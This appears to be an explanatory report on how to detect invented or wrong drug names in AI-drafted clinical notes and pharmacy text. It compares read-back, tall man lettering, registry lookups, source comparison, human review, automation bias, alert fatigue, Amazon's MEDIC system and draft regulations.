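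No pharmacy stocks "dimicillin", so a pharmacist cannot fill an order for it, even without recognising that the name is invented. If the order instead names a real but wrong drug, such as nifedipine, the pharmacy probably stocks it, and someone will notice the mistake only by asking why this patient needs it.

When a prescriber gives an order by telephone, read-back guards against mishearing. The listener writes the order down, reads the written words aloud and waits for the speaker to confirm or correct them. The listener reads from the page because someone can write down the wrong name and still repeat the right one from memory. For names and numbers that sound alike, the listener spells out the name and reads the digits separately, so "15" is read as "one five".

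Read-back checks an order against its source by repeating it to the person who gave it. If that person listens, it can catch both invented names and real names that are wrong. It can't correct a speaker who asked for the wrong drug, and it offers less protection if the order omits the patient's name or the reason for treatment.

An AI scribe could use the same procedure by reading out the medication list before the patient leaves. The doctor and the patient could then object to nifedipine, or to a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". This adds time to every visit, but both people still remember the conversation at that point.

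### Capital letters in similar names

Tall man lettering capitalizes the parts that differ between two similar names, as in predniSONE and prednisoLONE, to help readers notice the difference. The FDA and ISMP both publish lists of names they recommend writing this way.

*A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels* (Larmené-Beld, Alting and Taxis, 2018) collected 11 studies of the method, nearly all from laboratories. Participants typically looked for a named drug among similar ones or judged whether two names matched. The table shows error rates from five experiments.

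| Participants | Ordinary lettering | Tall man lettering |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people without medical training | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| 144 healthcare professionals | 22% | 16–18% |
| 40 engineering students | 24.2% | 8.0% |
| 40 pharmacy students | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| 102 people without medical training | 5.4% | 7.5% |

Four of the five experiments favour tall man lettering, but perhaps anything that makes a name easier to see helps, whether or not it marks the difference between names. In the test with 144 professionals, printing the whole name in capitals gave the same 16% error rate as the better tall man versions. The engineering students made fewer errors with bold type alone (5.1%) than with tall man lettering alone, and the fewest with both together (3.3%).

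The one hospital study of tall man lettering found no benefit. It examined 11 pairs of similar drug names across about 1.7 million US hospital stays by patients aged up to 20. Potential mix-ups ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 per 1,000 stays with the lettering and from 0.64 to 1.44 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers did not know whether, when or for which names each hospital had adopted the lettering, so they could have missed an effect, but the study gives no reason to expect a large one.

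Tall man lettering also distinguishes a drug name only from the name it was paired with. Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, scored 95 listed pairs with the FDA's similarity software, where 100 means identical. About half the pairs scored 70 or more, the FDA's threshold for high similarity. But 72% of the individual names were more similar to some other marketed drug than to their listed partner.

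Some pairs on the lists are not very similar. Metformin and metronidazole, an antibiotic, score only 46, so people may confuse them for reasons that lettering does not address. Morphine and hydromorphone, a stronger opioid, score 76 for spelling but 36 for sound, so read-back should distinguish them better than print does.

Karet also cites a review that found tall man lettering marginally effective, with more benefit for people who knew its purpose. The review suggested a "quasi-placebo effect". In AI output, the lettering can help a reader tell NIFEdipine from niMODipine, a related drug. But it can't show that the patient takes ibuprofen, and an invented name has no approved capitals.

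### Reviewing an AI draft

People who review AI drafts miss a large share of the errors that researchers plant in them. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians editing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). That paper tests language models as reviewers of AI-written notes and also collects other results for human readers. The table lists them with the pharmacists' result.

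| Task | Checkers | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies with planted errors (Biro and colleagues) | Physicians | About two-thirds to three-quarters |
| Facts left out of a clinical text, with the source alongside (Bedi and colleagues) | Clinicians | 49.6% |
| Missing words that the text itself gives away (Shen and colleagues) | 12 radiologists | 38.2% on average, from 8% to 58% |
| Wrong pill in a bottle (Lester and colleagues) | 30 pharmacists | 18.8% |

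The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but checkers missed the least when they had the narrowest question to answer. The pharmacists compared two pictures, while a physician reviewing a fluent draft reply has to work out which statements to compare with the patient's record. An AI scribe could make its note easier to review by showing each drug beside the transcript sentence it came from, so that the doctor has a series of small comparisons to make.

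The best model configurations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* caught 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions. The physicians in the simulation caught about the same share, though on different texts, so it is not clear that replacing the human reader with a model would solve the problem.

Proper review can also use up the time the draft was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, in which researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

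*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found much the same in live use. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. They didn't consistently save time, although many felt less burdened. A hospital that introduces drafts to save time gives its staff a reason to review them quickly. The editing also doesn't show that clinicians caught the errors, since they could shorten a message or improve its tone and still leave a wrong drug in it.

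### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

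Wrong suggestions made the radiologists much less accurate. The most experienced rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Choosing a rating involves more judgement than checking a drug name against a transcript, so the effect on names may be smaller. Still, the experiment shows that people who are able to find the right answer often fail to do so after seeing a wrong one.

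Training does not remove automation bias either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which gave one group error-free advice and the other advice with planted errors. About 70% consulted it, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

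Lester and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice on a task closer to checking names. Thirty pharmacists each judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI's advice. For half of them, the AI showed only whether the pills matched, and for the other half it also showed how certain it was. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Bottle and AI advice | No AI | Advice only | Advice with certainty |
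|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI advises accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI advises accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Good advice clearly helped, and wrong advice to reject a correct bottle did harm. The evidence is much less certain for the case that matters most for safety, when the AI approves the wrong pill. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each group made 30 decisions. The rates of 76.7% and 83.3% correspond to 23 and 25 decisions, so the apparent protection from showing the AI's certainty is a difference of two decisions.

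Showing reviewers the AI's certainty score would help only if the score were lower when the AI was wrong, which was not true of the translation model that Hakim and colleagues tested. Such a score could make a reviewer more likely to trust an error.

Another option is to withhold the AI's advice until the person has decided. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested this with 50 pharmacists and the same kind of bottle images. In one version, the advice was visible from the start, and in the other, it appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. Trust fell most when the AI interrupted to challenge a correct decision. The published results cover trust but not accuracy, so they don't show which version catches more wrong pills.

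Earlier studies cited by Kim and colleagues had mixed results on how the timing of advice affects accuracy. Physicians diagnosed cases better when the advice came after their own first judgement. Veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, because they rarely revised a decision they had already made. Giving advice later preserves an independent first check, but it helps only if people are willing to change their minds.

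A person and an AI can also fail on the same items. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI confused pills of the same colour and shape in 93% of its wrong identifications, and those pills are presumably the hardest for people to tell apart too. The same could happen with drug names. A clinician is likely to notice "tablecillin", but "dimicillin" looks plausible to a reader for the same reason a model might write it.

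*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that AI explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers. A link from each drug name to its registry entry may help more, because it makes the answer easier to verify rather than more persuasive.

### Why people miss rare faults more often

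In the pharmacists' experiment, 24 of every 100 bottles held the wrong pill, and Lester and colleagues had lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79%. With 30 participants, they needed frequent errors to measure anything. Faults are much rarer in practice, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Part of the explanation is that suspicion is a matter of degree. Suppose that each item gives the checker a feeling of suspicion with a score *s*. Correct items score 0 on average, faulty ones score *d*, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The checker flags an item if its score is above some threshold. If *p* is the share of items that are faulty and a miss is *k* times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

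*s* = *d*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*) / (*pk*)] / *d*

As faults become rarer, *p* falls and the threshold rises. A slightly odd item is then much more likely to be correct, so the checker needs stronger evidence to stop.

The pharmacists' unaided results correspond to a *d* of about 2.5. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the formula gives these error rates for a checker of that ability:

| Share of items that are faulty | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
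|---|---|---|
| 24% | 22% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 0.003% |

The first row is close to the pharmacists' results of 18.8% and 5.4%. The other rows are calculated, not measured, and show how far the miss rate could rise with no change in the checker's eyesight or knowledge.

A pharmacist would treat a missed wrong pill as much worse than a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad and 1% of bottles are wrong, the formula gives a miss rate of about 10% and a false alarm rate of nearly 11%. With 1,215 prescriptions a week, the pharmacist would catch about 11 of 12 wrong bottles and stop about 128 correct ones. Few pharmacies could stop that many correct bottles, so the pressure to get through the queue pushes the threshold back up.

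Attention also fades during long, repetitive tasks, as Lester and colleagues point out, and a reader who rarely finds an error has little to restore it. Trust in the machine tends to rise each time it is right. Dratsch and colleagues started with only 10 correct suggestions, whereas a doctor might sign hundreds of accurate notes before one contains an invented drug.

Better models therefore make human review less productive. At the rates in the last two rows of the table, a reviewer who reads 100,000 drug names, 1% of them faulty, catches about 280 of the 1,000 faults and misses 720. When a better model reduces the faults to 0.1%, the reviewer still reads every name but catches about 7 of the 100 faults and misses 93, which is about one fault found per 15,000 names. Patients are much safer with the better model, but almost all of the gain comes from the model.

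The calculation also means that a trial with many planted errors probably makes human review look better than it is in daily use. A hospital could get a more realistic figure by occasionally adding a known error to a draft and recording whether the doctor catches it. Software would remove the error before the note enters the record. A registry lookup does not become less reliable when errors are rare, because it applies the same rule to every name.

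### Recognising an invented name

A reviewer who hasn't looked a name up can judge only whether it seems familiar. Karet puts the number of generic drug names at more than 10,000, and brand names add many more. No clinician knows them all, so an unfamiliar name may be invented or may belong to a drug from another specialty.

A drug name that a reader doesn't recognise is still more likely to be real than invented. Suppose that notes contain 10,000 drug names, of which 5 are invented, and that the reader does not recognise 1% of the real ones. The reader then meets about 100 unfamiliar real names and 5 invented ones. A reader who assumes that unfamiliar names are real will be right about 95% of the time but will miss all 5 invented ones. Telling this reader to be more careful won't help, because the note doesn't contain the information needed. Looking up the 105 unfamiliar names would show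 whether nearly all of them are real.

Expertise could make a reviewer better or worse at catching invented drug names. Pharmacists know more drugs than most doctors do, so fewer real names seem unfamiliar to them and an invented one stands out more. But they also know that "-cillin" marks a penicillin, so they could classify the invented name "dimicillin" as one as readily as a model does.

The nursing and pharmacy experiments described above used real drugs, so they do not measure whether people recognise invented ones. A direct test would be simple to run with the fake drug names that Mo and colleagues made for language models. Researchers could mix these with the names of rare real drugs, ask pharmacists which drugs exist, and repeat the test with the names inside ordinary medication lists. The share of real drugs they rejected would matter as much as the share of fake ones they accepted.

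The closest evidence so far comes from publishing. Researchers cited the invented disease bixonimania, and the reviewers and editors of a peer-reviewed journal did not catch it. They had more time than a doctor who signs notes between patients, though they may never have opened the preprint. In the GSK and Harvard translation study, experts identified invented drug information, but they had a reliable reference translation to compare with the model's.

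### Faults that only people notice

Human review is still useful because people can notice faults that nobody thought to program a check for. Fox and colleagues sorted the scribes' failures into categories from earlier research, but one failure fitted none of them. A clinician had mentioned a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, and two of the products recorded that the patient had received it. The treatment was real and the clinician had named it, so both a registry lookup and a comparison of names would have accepted it. The clinician would have known at once that the note was wrong.

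People in different roles also notice different things. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, physicians were more likely to spot a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates and choosing the right syringe. A second reader may therefore catch more of the errors the first reader missed if they come from different professions.

Patients know things that no registry contains, such as what they take every morning and why they came. In a hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, patients and families helped detect about one in ten medication errors. A patient who came about menstrual cramps and finds nifedipine on the medication list can ask why it is there without knowing what the drug is.

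## Combining the checks and handling what they flag

The four kinds of check catch different faults and have different drawbacks. The table summarises the evidence on each, with drug names as the example.

| | Fixed list | Registry lookup | Source comparison | Review by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated name | Prevents it, but may put a real drug in its place | Flags it, if the software recognises it as a drug name | Flags it, unless the software searches only for listed drugs | Unreliable unless the reader looks the name up |
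| Misspelling | Often corrects it | Flags it, unless it spells another drug | Usually flags it, but may miss it if the correct name also appears | Sometimes catches it |
| Wrong real drug | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it | Sometimes catches it |
| Real drug nobody mentioned | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it | Sometimes catches it |
| Typical miss | Dicloxacillin written instead of "dimicillin" | Nifedipine in place of ibuprofen | An error already in the transcript | A plausible name in a fluent draft |
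| Main cost | Blocks unlisted drugs and needs access to the model | False alarms for new, foreign and trial drugs | Needs a stored source, and flags harmless differences in wording | Staff time |
| Evidence | Good for code, indirect for drug names | Good for software packages and references, weak for clinical notes | One test on 20 translated reports; stronger for bar codes | Many studies with mixed results, none on invented drug names |

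A registry lookup and a source comparison each catch some errors that the other misses. The comparison can catch nifedipine written in place of ibuprofen, and the lookup can catch "hyperactivated antibiotics" copied from a faulty transcript.

Patient safety specialists describe layered checks with the "Swiss cheese model". Every layer has holes, and an error reaches the patient only if the holes line up, as Daniel Tawfik of Stanford Medicine explains in *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (Stanford University, 2025). More errors get through when the layers tend to miss the same ones.

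### When miss rates multiply

Suppose a batch of notes contains 1,000 faulty names and two checks each miss 10% of them. The first check lets 100 through. If the second check's misses have nothing to do with the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, and the combined miss rate is 1%. If it misses half of what the first missed, 50 get through, and the combined rate is 5%. In general,

combined miss rate = *m*₁ × *c*

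where *m*₁ is the first check's miss rate and *c* is the share of the first check's misses that the second also misses. Only if the checks fail independently does *c* equal the second check's ordinary miss rate. A hospital therefore can't work out the combined rate from two vendors' separate figures. It has to run the second check on names that got past the first.

Adding copies of the same check soon stops helping. Suppose that one kind of check can never catch 5% of faulty names, and that each check of this kind also misses about 5.3% of the rest at random. One check then misses 10% of all faulty names, two miss 5.3% and three miss 5.0%. More copies can't bring the rate below 5%. A different kind of check would make a better third layer, even if it missed 40% of all faulty names, including 40% of those the first kind can never catch. It would cut the rate from 5.3% to about 2.1%.

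Combining checks also affects false alarms. If two checks each flag 1% of correct names, but rarely the same ones, acting on a flag from either check raises the false alarm rate to about 2%. Acting only when both checks flag a name removes nearly all the false alarms. But if each check independently misses 10% of faulty names, this rule raises the miss rate to 19%, because a faulty name gets through whenever either check misses it.

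A later check can look useless because an earlier one has already removed the faults it would catch. Challa and colleagues ran three checks in sequence on 512 artificial cancer records. The first tested whether each record was complete and correctly formatted, and rejected 148. The second checked for terms from SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary, and rejected another 24. The third tested whether the cancer stage was logically possible, and rejected none. Only one of the models that wrote the records had produced impossible stages, and the first check had already excluded its output. The third check would have rejected records that passed the first two but had impossible stages.

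### Checks that share a weakness

Asking a second language model to check the first one's names looks like a cheap independent opinion, but models often make the same mistakes. Churilov compared the package names that each pair of models invented. On average, the names that both models invented made up 22% of the pair's combined list. If *J* is this overlap and the two lists are equally long, the share of one model's inventions that the other also invented is

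2*J* / (1 + *J*)

which comes to about 36%. Unrelated errors would hardly ever coincide, given how many names a model could make up. The shared names are also the ones that models write most often. The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of the occasions on which a model wrote one.

A checker from a different company is not necessarily independent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic, had one of the lowest overlaps, at 17.6%. DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 34.2%.

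These figures cover names that models produce, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models check names. A model might write a fabricated name but reject the same name when asked directly whether it is real. Still, it is safer to use a model to narrow down the suspicious names and then look them up in a database to confirm which exist, as in the audit of medical references.

People and models often seem to miss different errors. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which model screening combined with physician review detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone. Each must have caught some errors that the other missed, although this doesn't show that their failures were independent.

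Two checks that use the same dictionary share its gaps and its false entries. Suppose a hospital runs a registry lookup and a source comparison, and both find drug names by searching the text for RxNorm entries. Both will miss any invented name that isn't in RxNorm, such as "dimicillin". Buying the checks from different vendors would not help if both rely on RxNorm in this way.

A "verified" mark beside a drug name can make a reviewer more likely to miss errors that the software can't detect. If a lookup finds nifedipine in the registry and displays a green tick, the tick means only that the drug exists, but a busy doctor may take it to mean that the note is right. Suppose a doctor misses 50% of real but wrong drugs without a tick and, because of automation bias, 80% with one. The lookup catches none of these errors, so adding it would raise the combined miss rate for them from 50% to 80%.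 A label such as "listed drug, not found in transcript" would show the doctor what the software had checked and what still needs attention.

Human checks can also fail together when no AI is involved. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib et al., 2024) describes a case in a Saudi hospital group in which a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all bypassed an allergy alert, and the patient was harmed. Any of the three could have stopped the drug, but they had probably all seen so many irrelevant alerts that they had learned to dismiss them.

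### What to do with a flagged name

Software can respond to a flag by blocking the name, asking the model again, replacing the name with the nearest match, or sending it to a person. The best response depends on the fault, which the software can't observe directly. A registry lookup and a source comparison together narrow down the possibilities:

| In the registry? | In the source? | Likely explanation | Suitable response |
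|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The name is probably correct | Accept it |
| Yes | No | A wrong real drug, one nobody mentioned, or a reasonable inference | Send it to a person with the relevant part of the source |
| No | Yes | A new, foreign or trial drug, or an error in the transcript | Keep the wording, hold any order and check the recording |
| No | No | A fabricated name or a misspelling | Ask the model once more, suggest a close match that is in the source, or hold it for a person |

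Nobody has tested this scheme as a whole, but it follows from what each check can detect. Even the first row is not completely safe, because the patient may have stopped taking the drug years ago.

**Blocking** suits a name that is about to trigger an action, such as a drug order or a command to install software. A short delay usually does little harm compared with giving the wrong drug or running malicious code. But the software should block only the action. If it deletes an unlisted name from the note, it may remove the only record that a patient takes a trial drug. Staff also need to be able to override the block in an emergency, as they can with a dispensing cabinet.

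**Asking again** works best when the pipeline can check the new answer against something other than the registry. Suppose each attempt gives the right drug 50% of the time, an invented one 30% of the time and a real but wrong one 20% of the time. Software that keeps asking until the name is in the registry will end with a wrong drug 29% of the time (20 / (50 + 20)), up from 20% on a single attempt. Comparing each new answer with the source would prevent most of these errors. A limit of one or two retries also stops the model from trying names until one passes.

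**Replacing** a name works when it is an obvious misspelling. If the note has "metfornin" and the transcript has "metformin", the software has good evidence for the correction. If the source doesn't support a correction, replacing the name with its nearest match is a guess.

Silent replacement is dangerous even if most of the corrections are right. Like forced substitution, it can turn an invented name into a real but wrong one, which a later lookup will accept. The reviewer no longer sees the strange word that might have prompted a question. The hospital also can no longer count how often its scribe invents drugs, so it may conclude that the problem has gone away. The software should keep the original wording visible and record who accepted each correction.

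*Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 review, similarly recommends always sending language-model alerts to a clinician and never changing a patient's medicines automatically. One reason is that GPT-4 missed several clinically significant drug interactions in simulated cases.

**Sending the name to a person** suits cases where the drug is real but the source doesn't support it, because these can take judgement, such as deciding whether "my water tablet" means furosemide. The reviewer needs the passage or the few seconds of audio that the name should have come from. Without it, they can only judge whether the drug sounds plausible, and an unsupported drug such as nifedipine can sound plausible. Of the possible responses, this is the easiest to overuse.

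### Warnings that people dismiss

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that gives too many warnings. A drug-allergy alert appears when someone orders a medicine for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it or to a related drug. Abu Esba and colleagues cite a systematic review by Luri and colleagues, which found that staff overrode 97% of these alerts. Harm followed 0% to 6% of the overrides, which suggests that staff were usually right to dismiss the alerts.

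The override rate for drug-allergy alerts has risen over time. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier studies in which staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode about 50% of these alerts in 1995 and about 80% in 2002. The paper's own study covered some 355,000 alerts for opioids at two Boston hospitals between 2004 and 2013. In 2013, staff overrode 89.7% of that year's alerts. They overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often as the rest (87.8% compared with 89%).

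The accuracy of the match made a larger difference. Staff overrode about 74% of alerts when the patient's recorded allergy was to the same drug, and 91% when it was only to a related drug. Related-drug alerts made up 87% of the total. In 29% of overrides, staff said the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, which the software could have determined from earlier orders.

Removing the alerts for related drugs would have cut the total number of alerts by 87%, but staff cancelled about 28,000 orders after those alerts, or 70% of the roughly 39,800 orders cancelled after any alert. The study does not show how many of these cancellations prevented harm and how many denied a patient a suitable painkiller. Before removing a noisy alert, a hospital should check what happened in the few cases where staff accepted the warning.

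The Saudi hospital group made a small set of alerts harder to dismiss. Since 2023, its software has required a second prescriber's signature when an order contains the same ingredient that caused the patient's allergy and the recorded reaction was severe, such as anaphylaxis or a blistering rash. The second prescriber can reject the order, but if they approve it, the software also orders an emergency anaphylaxis kit. The team left out related drugs because many of those alerts would have been irrelevant.

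The design follows from the Boston finding that people respond more to exact matches, but it is unproven. Abu Esba and colleagues planned two years of monitoring but did not report outcomes. The second signature could also become a formality, as it often does when two nurses check a dose.

Overrides can cancel most of the benefit of an accurate check. If a lookup flags 99% of fabricated names but users dismiss 70% of the correct flags, about 70% of the fabricated names get through instead of 1%. The 70% dismissal rate is an assumption, close to the override rate in Boston for exact matches with life-threatening reactions. Many of the Boston overrides may have been justified, but dismissing a correct flag on an invented drug is never justified.

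The number of flags matters as well as the share that are right. In the earlier base-rate example, about five out of six flags were false, although the check wrongly flagged only 1% of correct names. A doctor whose notes contain 100 drug names a day would see about one flag a day, of which one a week would be correct, and this may be tolerable. With a poorly fitted registry, the false alarm rate might be 5.9%. The doctor would then see six flags a day, still with only one correct flag a week, and would soon learn to ignore them.

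A check whose flags are mostly false should not interrupt a doctor each time. The software can first look up the flagged name's synonyms, then search a second registry and the patient's medication list. A pharmacist can review the remaining names in a batch and add each real drug to the check's list of known drugs, so that it isn't flagged again the next day. The software should interrupt the doctor only when a flagged name is about to become an order. The hospital needs to track how many flags turn out to be right, because a high override rate alone doesn't show whether the users or the software are at fault.

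### A layered system at Amazon Pharmacy

The system that Pais and colleagues tested at Amazon Pharmacy, called MEDIC, shows how several layers work together in practice. It handles the directions on a prescription, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". Technicians normally type these into the pharmacy's system from the prescriber's wording, and a pharmacist checks the result. MEDIC suggests the text to the technician in three stages:

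1. Hundreds of rules written with pharmacists' knowledge expand abbreviations and tidy the prescriber's text.
2. A small language model labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. The team trained it on 1,000 directions labelled by experts and 10,000 artificial ones built from them.
3. Software assembles the parts into a standard sentence and fills in some missing details from a drug catalogue. The catalogue combines RxNorm, daily updates from the FDA and Amazon's own data.

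The model extracts information instead of writing freely, which leaves it less room to invent anything. MEDIC also withholds its suggestion if any of five rules applies:

- A part of the direction contradicts the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
- The model finds more than one value for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one.
- There is no frequency.
- There is no dose for a tablet or capsule.

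These rules stopped MEDIC in roughly 20% of cases, a figure that Amazon rounded heavily for confidentiality. The technician then types the direction without a suggestion, so a block delays the prescription but does not stop it.

MEDIC outperformed its closest rival because it withheld some suggestions. The rival, a language model trained on 1.5 million directions, always gave an answer. The team counted suggestions that would have caused a near miss, an error that the pharmacist catches before it reaches the patient. Across 1,200 prescriptions, the rival produced 1.51 times as many of these as MEDIC. But on the prescriptions for which MEDIC gave a suggestion, the rival produced only 0.58 times as many.

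For every 100 errors MEDIC made, the rival made about 58 on the cases MEDIC answered and 93 on the cases MEDIC declined. The five rules therefore identified the difficult prescriptions well, while the rival's own confidence score stayed misleadingly high on them. Applying MEDIC's rules to the rival's output might have worked better than either system alone, although the rules would need adapting to a model that writes whole sentences.

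This comparison leaves out the errors technicians make when they type the difficult directions themselves, so it favours a system that declines to answer. In the live test, which included those errors, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with Amazon's previous software, and technicians made 44% fewer edits to the suggestions they adopted.

The fall in near misses is encouraging, but it could have two causes other than MEDIC's accuracy. The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have improved in the meantime. Pharmacists may also have begun to trust the neater text and checked it less carefully. Since a near miss is an error that a pharmacist caught, the count would then fall while more errors reached patients. Counting the errors that pharmacists missed would settle the question, but those are much harder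 to find.

MEDIC also compares the technician's typed direction with the prescriber's and flags differences. It flagged 95.1% of a set of past errors. Pharmacists had caught all of these errors, so the result doesn't show how many of the errors pharmacists miss it would flag, and those matter most for a combined system. Pais and colleagues report that its performance in live use differed from this figure, and they attribute the difference to human behaviour, system limitations and data quality.

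The two functions share the first two stages and the drug catalogue, so they are not independent. If the model misreads "weekly" as "daily" and the technician accepts the suggestion, the second function may misread the prescriber's text in the same way and find no difference. For methotrexate, which some patients take once a week, that error can be fatal. The pharmacist is a more independent check because they read the original.

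MEDIC also does not check whether the drug entered is the right one. If someone enters nifedipine instead of ibuprofen, MEDIC could produce clear and correct directions for the wrong drug.

Amazon states that a pharmacist still reviews every prescription. Tawfik told Stanford University that pharmacists may catch important things that an AI system can't. The approach has spread to at least one much larger chain, CVS Health, which has about 9,000 pharmacies. It uses open-source language models to interpret prescribers' directions. Chain Store Age's *CVS Health embeds AI into pharmacy dispensing* reports that the company now fills prescriptions faster, but gives no error rates.

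### What regulators ask for

The strictest proposal so far is *Annex 22*, a draft addition on AI to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. The draft, published by PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, would bar language models from any use that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The same ban would cover other models that can give different outputs for the same input. Under this version, adding guardrails would not make a language model acceptable for a critical use. In other uses, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure that its outputs are suitable.

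The final text may not keep the ban. Many respondents to the 2025 consultation wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop in June and July 2026 and was still considering the responses, according to its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*. The agency also asked for expert advice on guardrails, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Under its work plan, the agency aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, according to Scilife. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still called it a draft.

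The draft's other requirements apply to models that always give the same output for the same input, such as one that accepts or rejects products on a production line. Several would also be useful for checks on names:

- The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process works.
- The test data must include rare cases, be large enough for reliable statistics and stay separate from the data used to develop the model.
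- If the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided".
- The company must assess any change to the model and justify a decision not to test it again.

Most hospitals would struggle to meet the first requirement, because few know how many wrong names their staff miss now. Buyers of the AI scribes that came without version numbers would struggle with the last. MEDIC's fixed rules serve the same purpose as an "undecided" result without relying on the model's confidence.

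The draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any manual task. For critical processes, this may mean checking every output. A signature on each note would not meet that standard unless someone also measured how many errors the signer caught.

Annex 22 covers factories, so it would not apply to a doctor's AI scribe or a community pharmacy. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) covers drug-safety work, such as translating side-effect reports. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) wrote it with experts from regulators, companies and universities. The document offers principles, not binding rules, and does not exclude language models.

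CIOMS bases the amount of oversight on how much harm an error could do and whether the AI works alone or with a person. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", where the person and the machine reach a decision together, from a "human on the loop", where the machine produces a result and a person checks it. A drug name in a side-effect report would probably need close oversight under either arrangement, because an error can link the side effect to the wrong product.

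The CIOMS guidance also suggests adding extra examples of rare events to the test data, since an ordinary sample may contain too few to measure a miss rate. But this makes a check's flags look more reliable than they will be in use. If a quarter of the names in a test were fabricated, 97% of the flags from the check in the base-rate example would be correct, compared with about one in six in ordinary notes.
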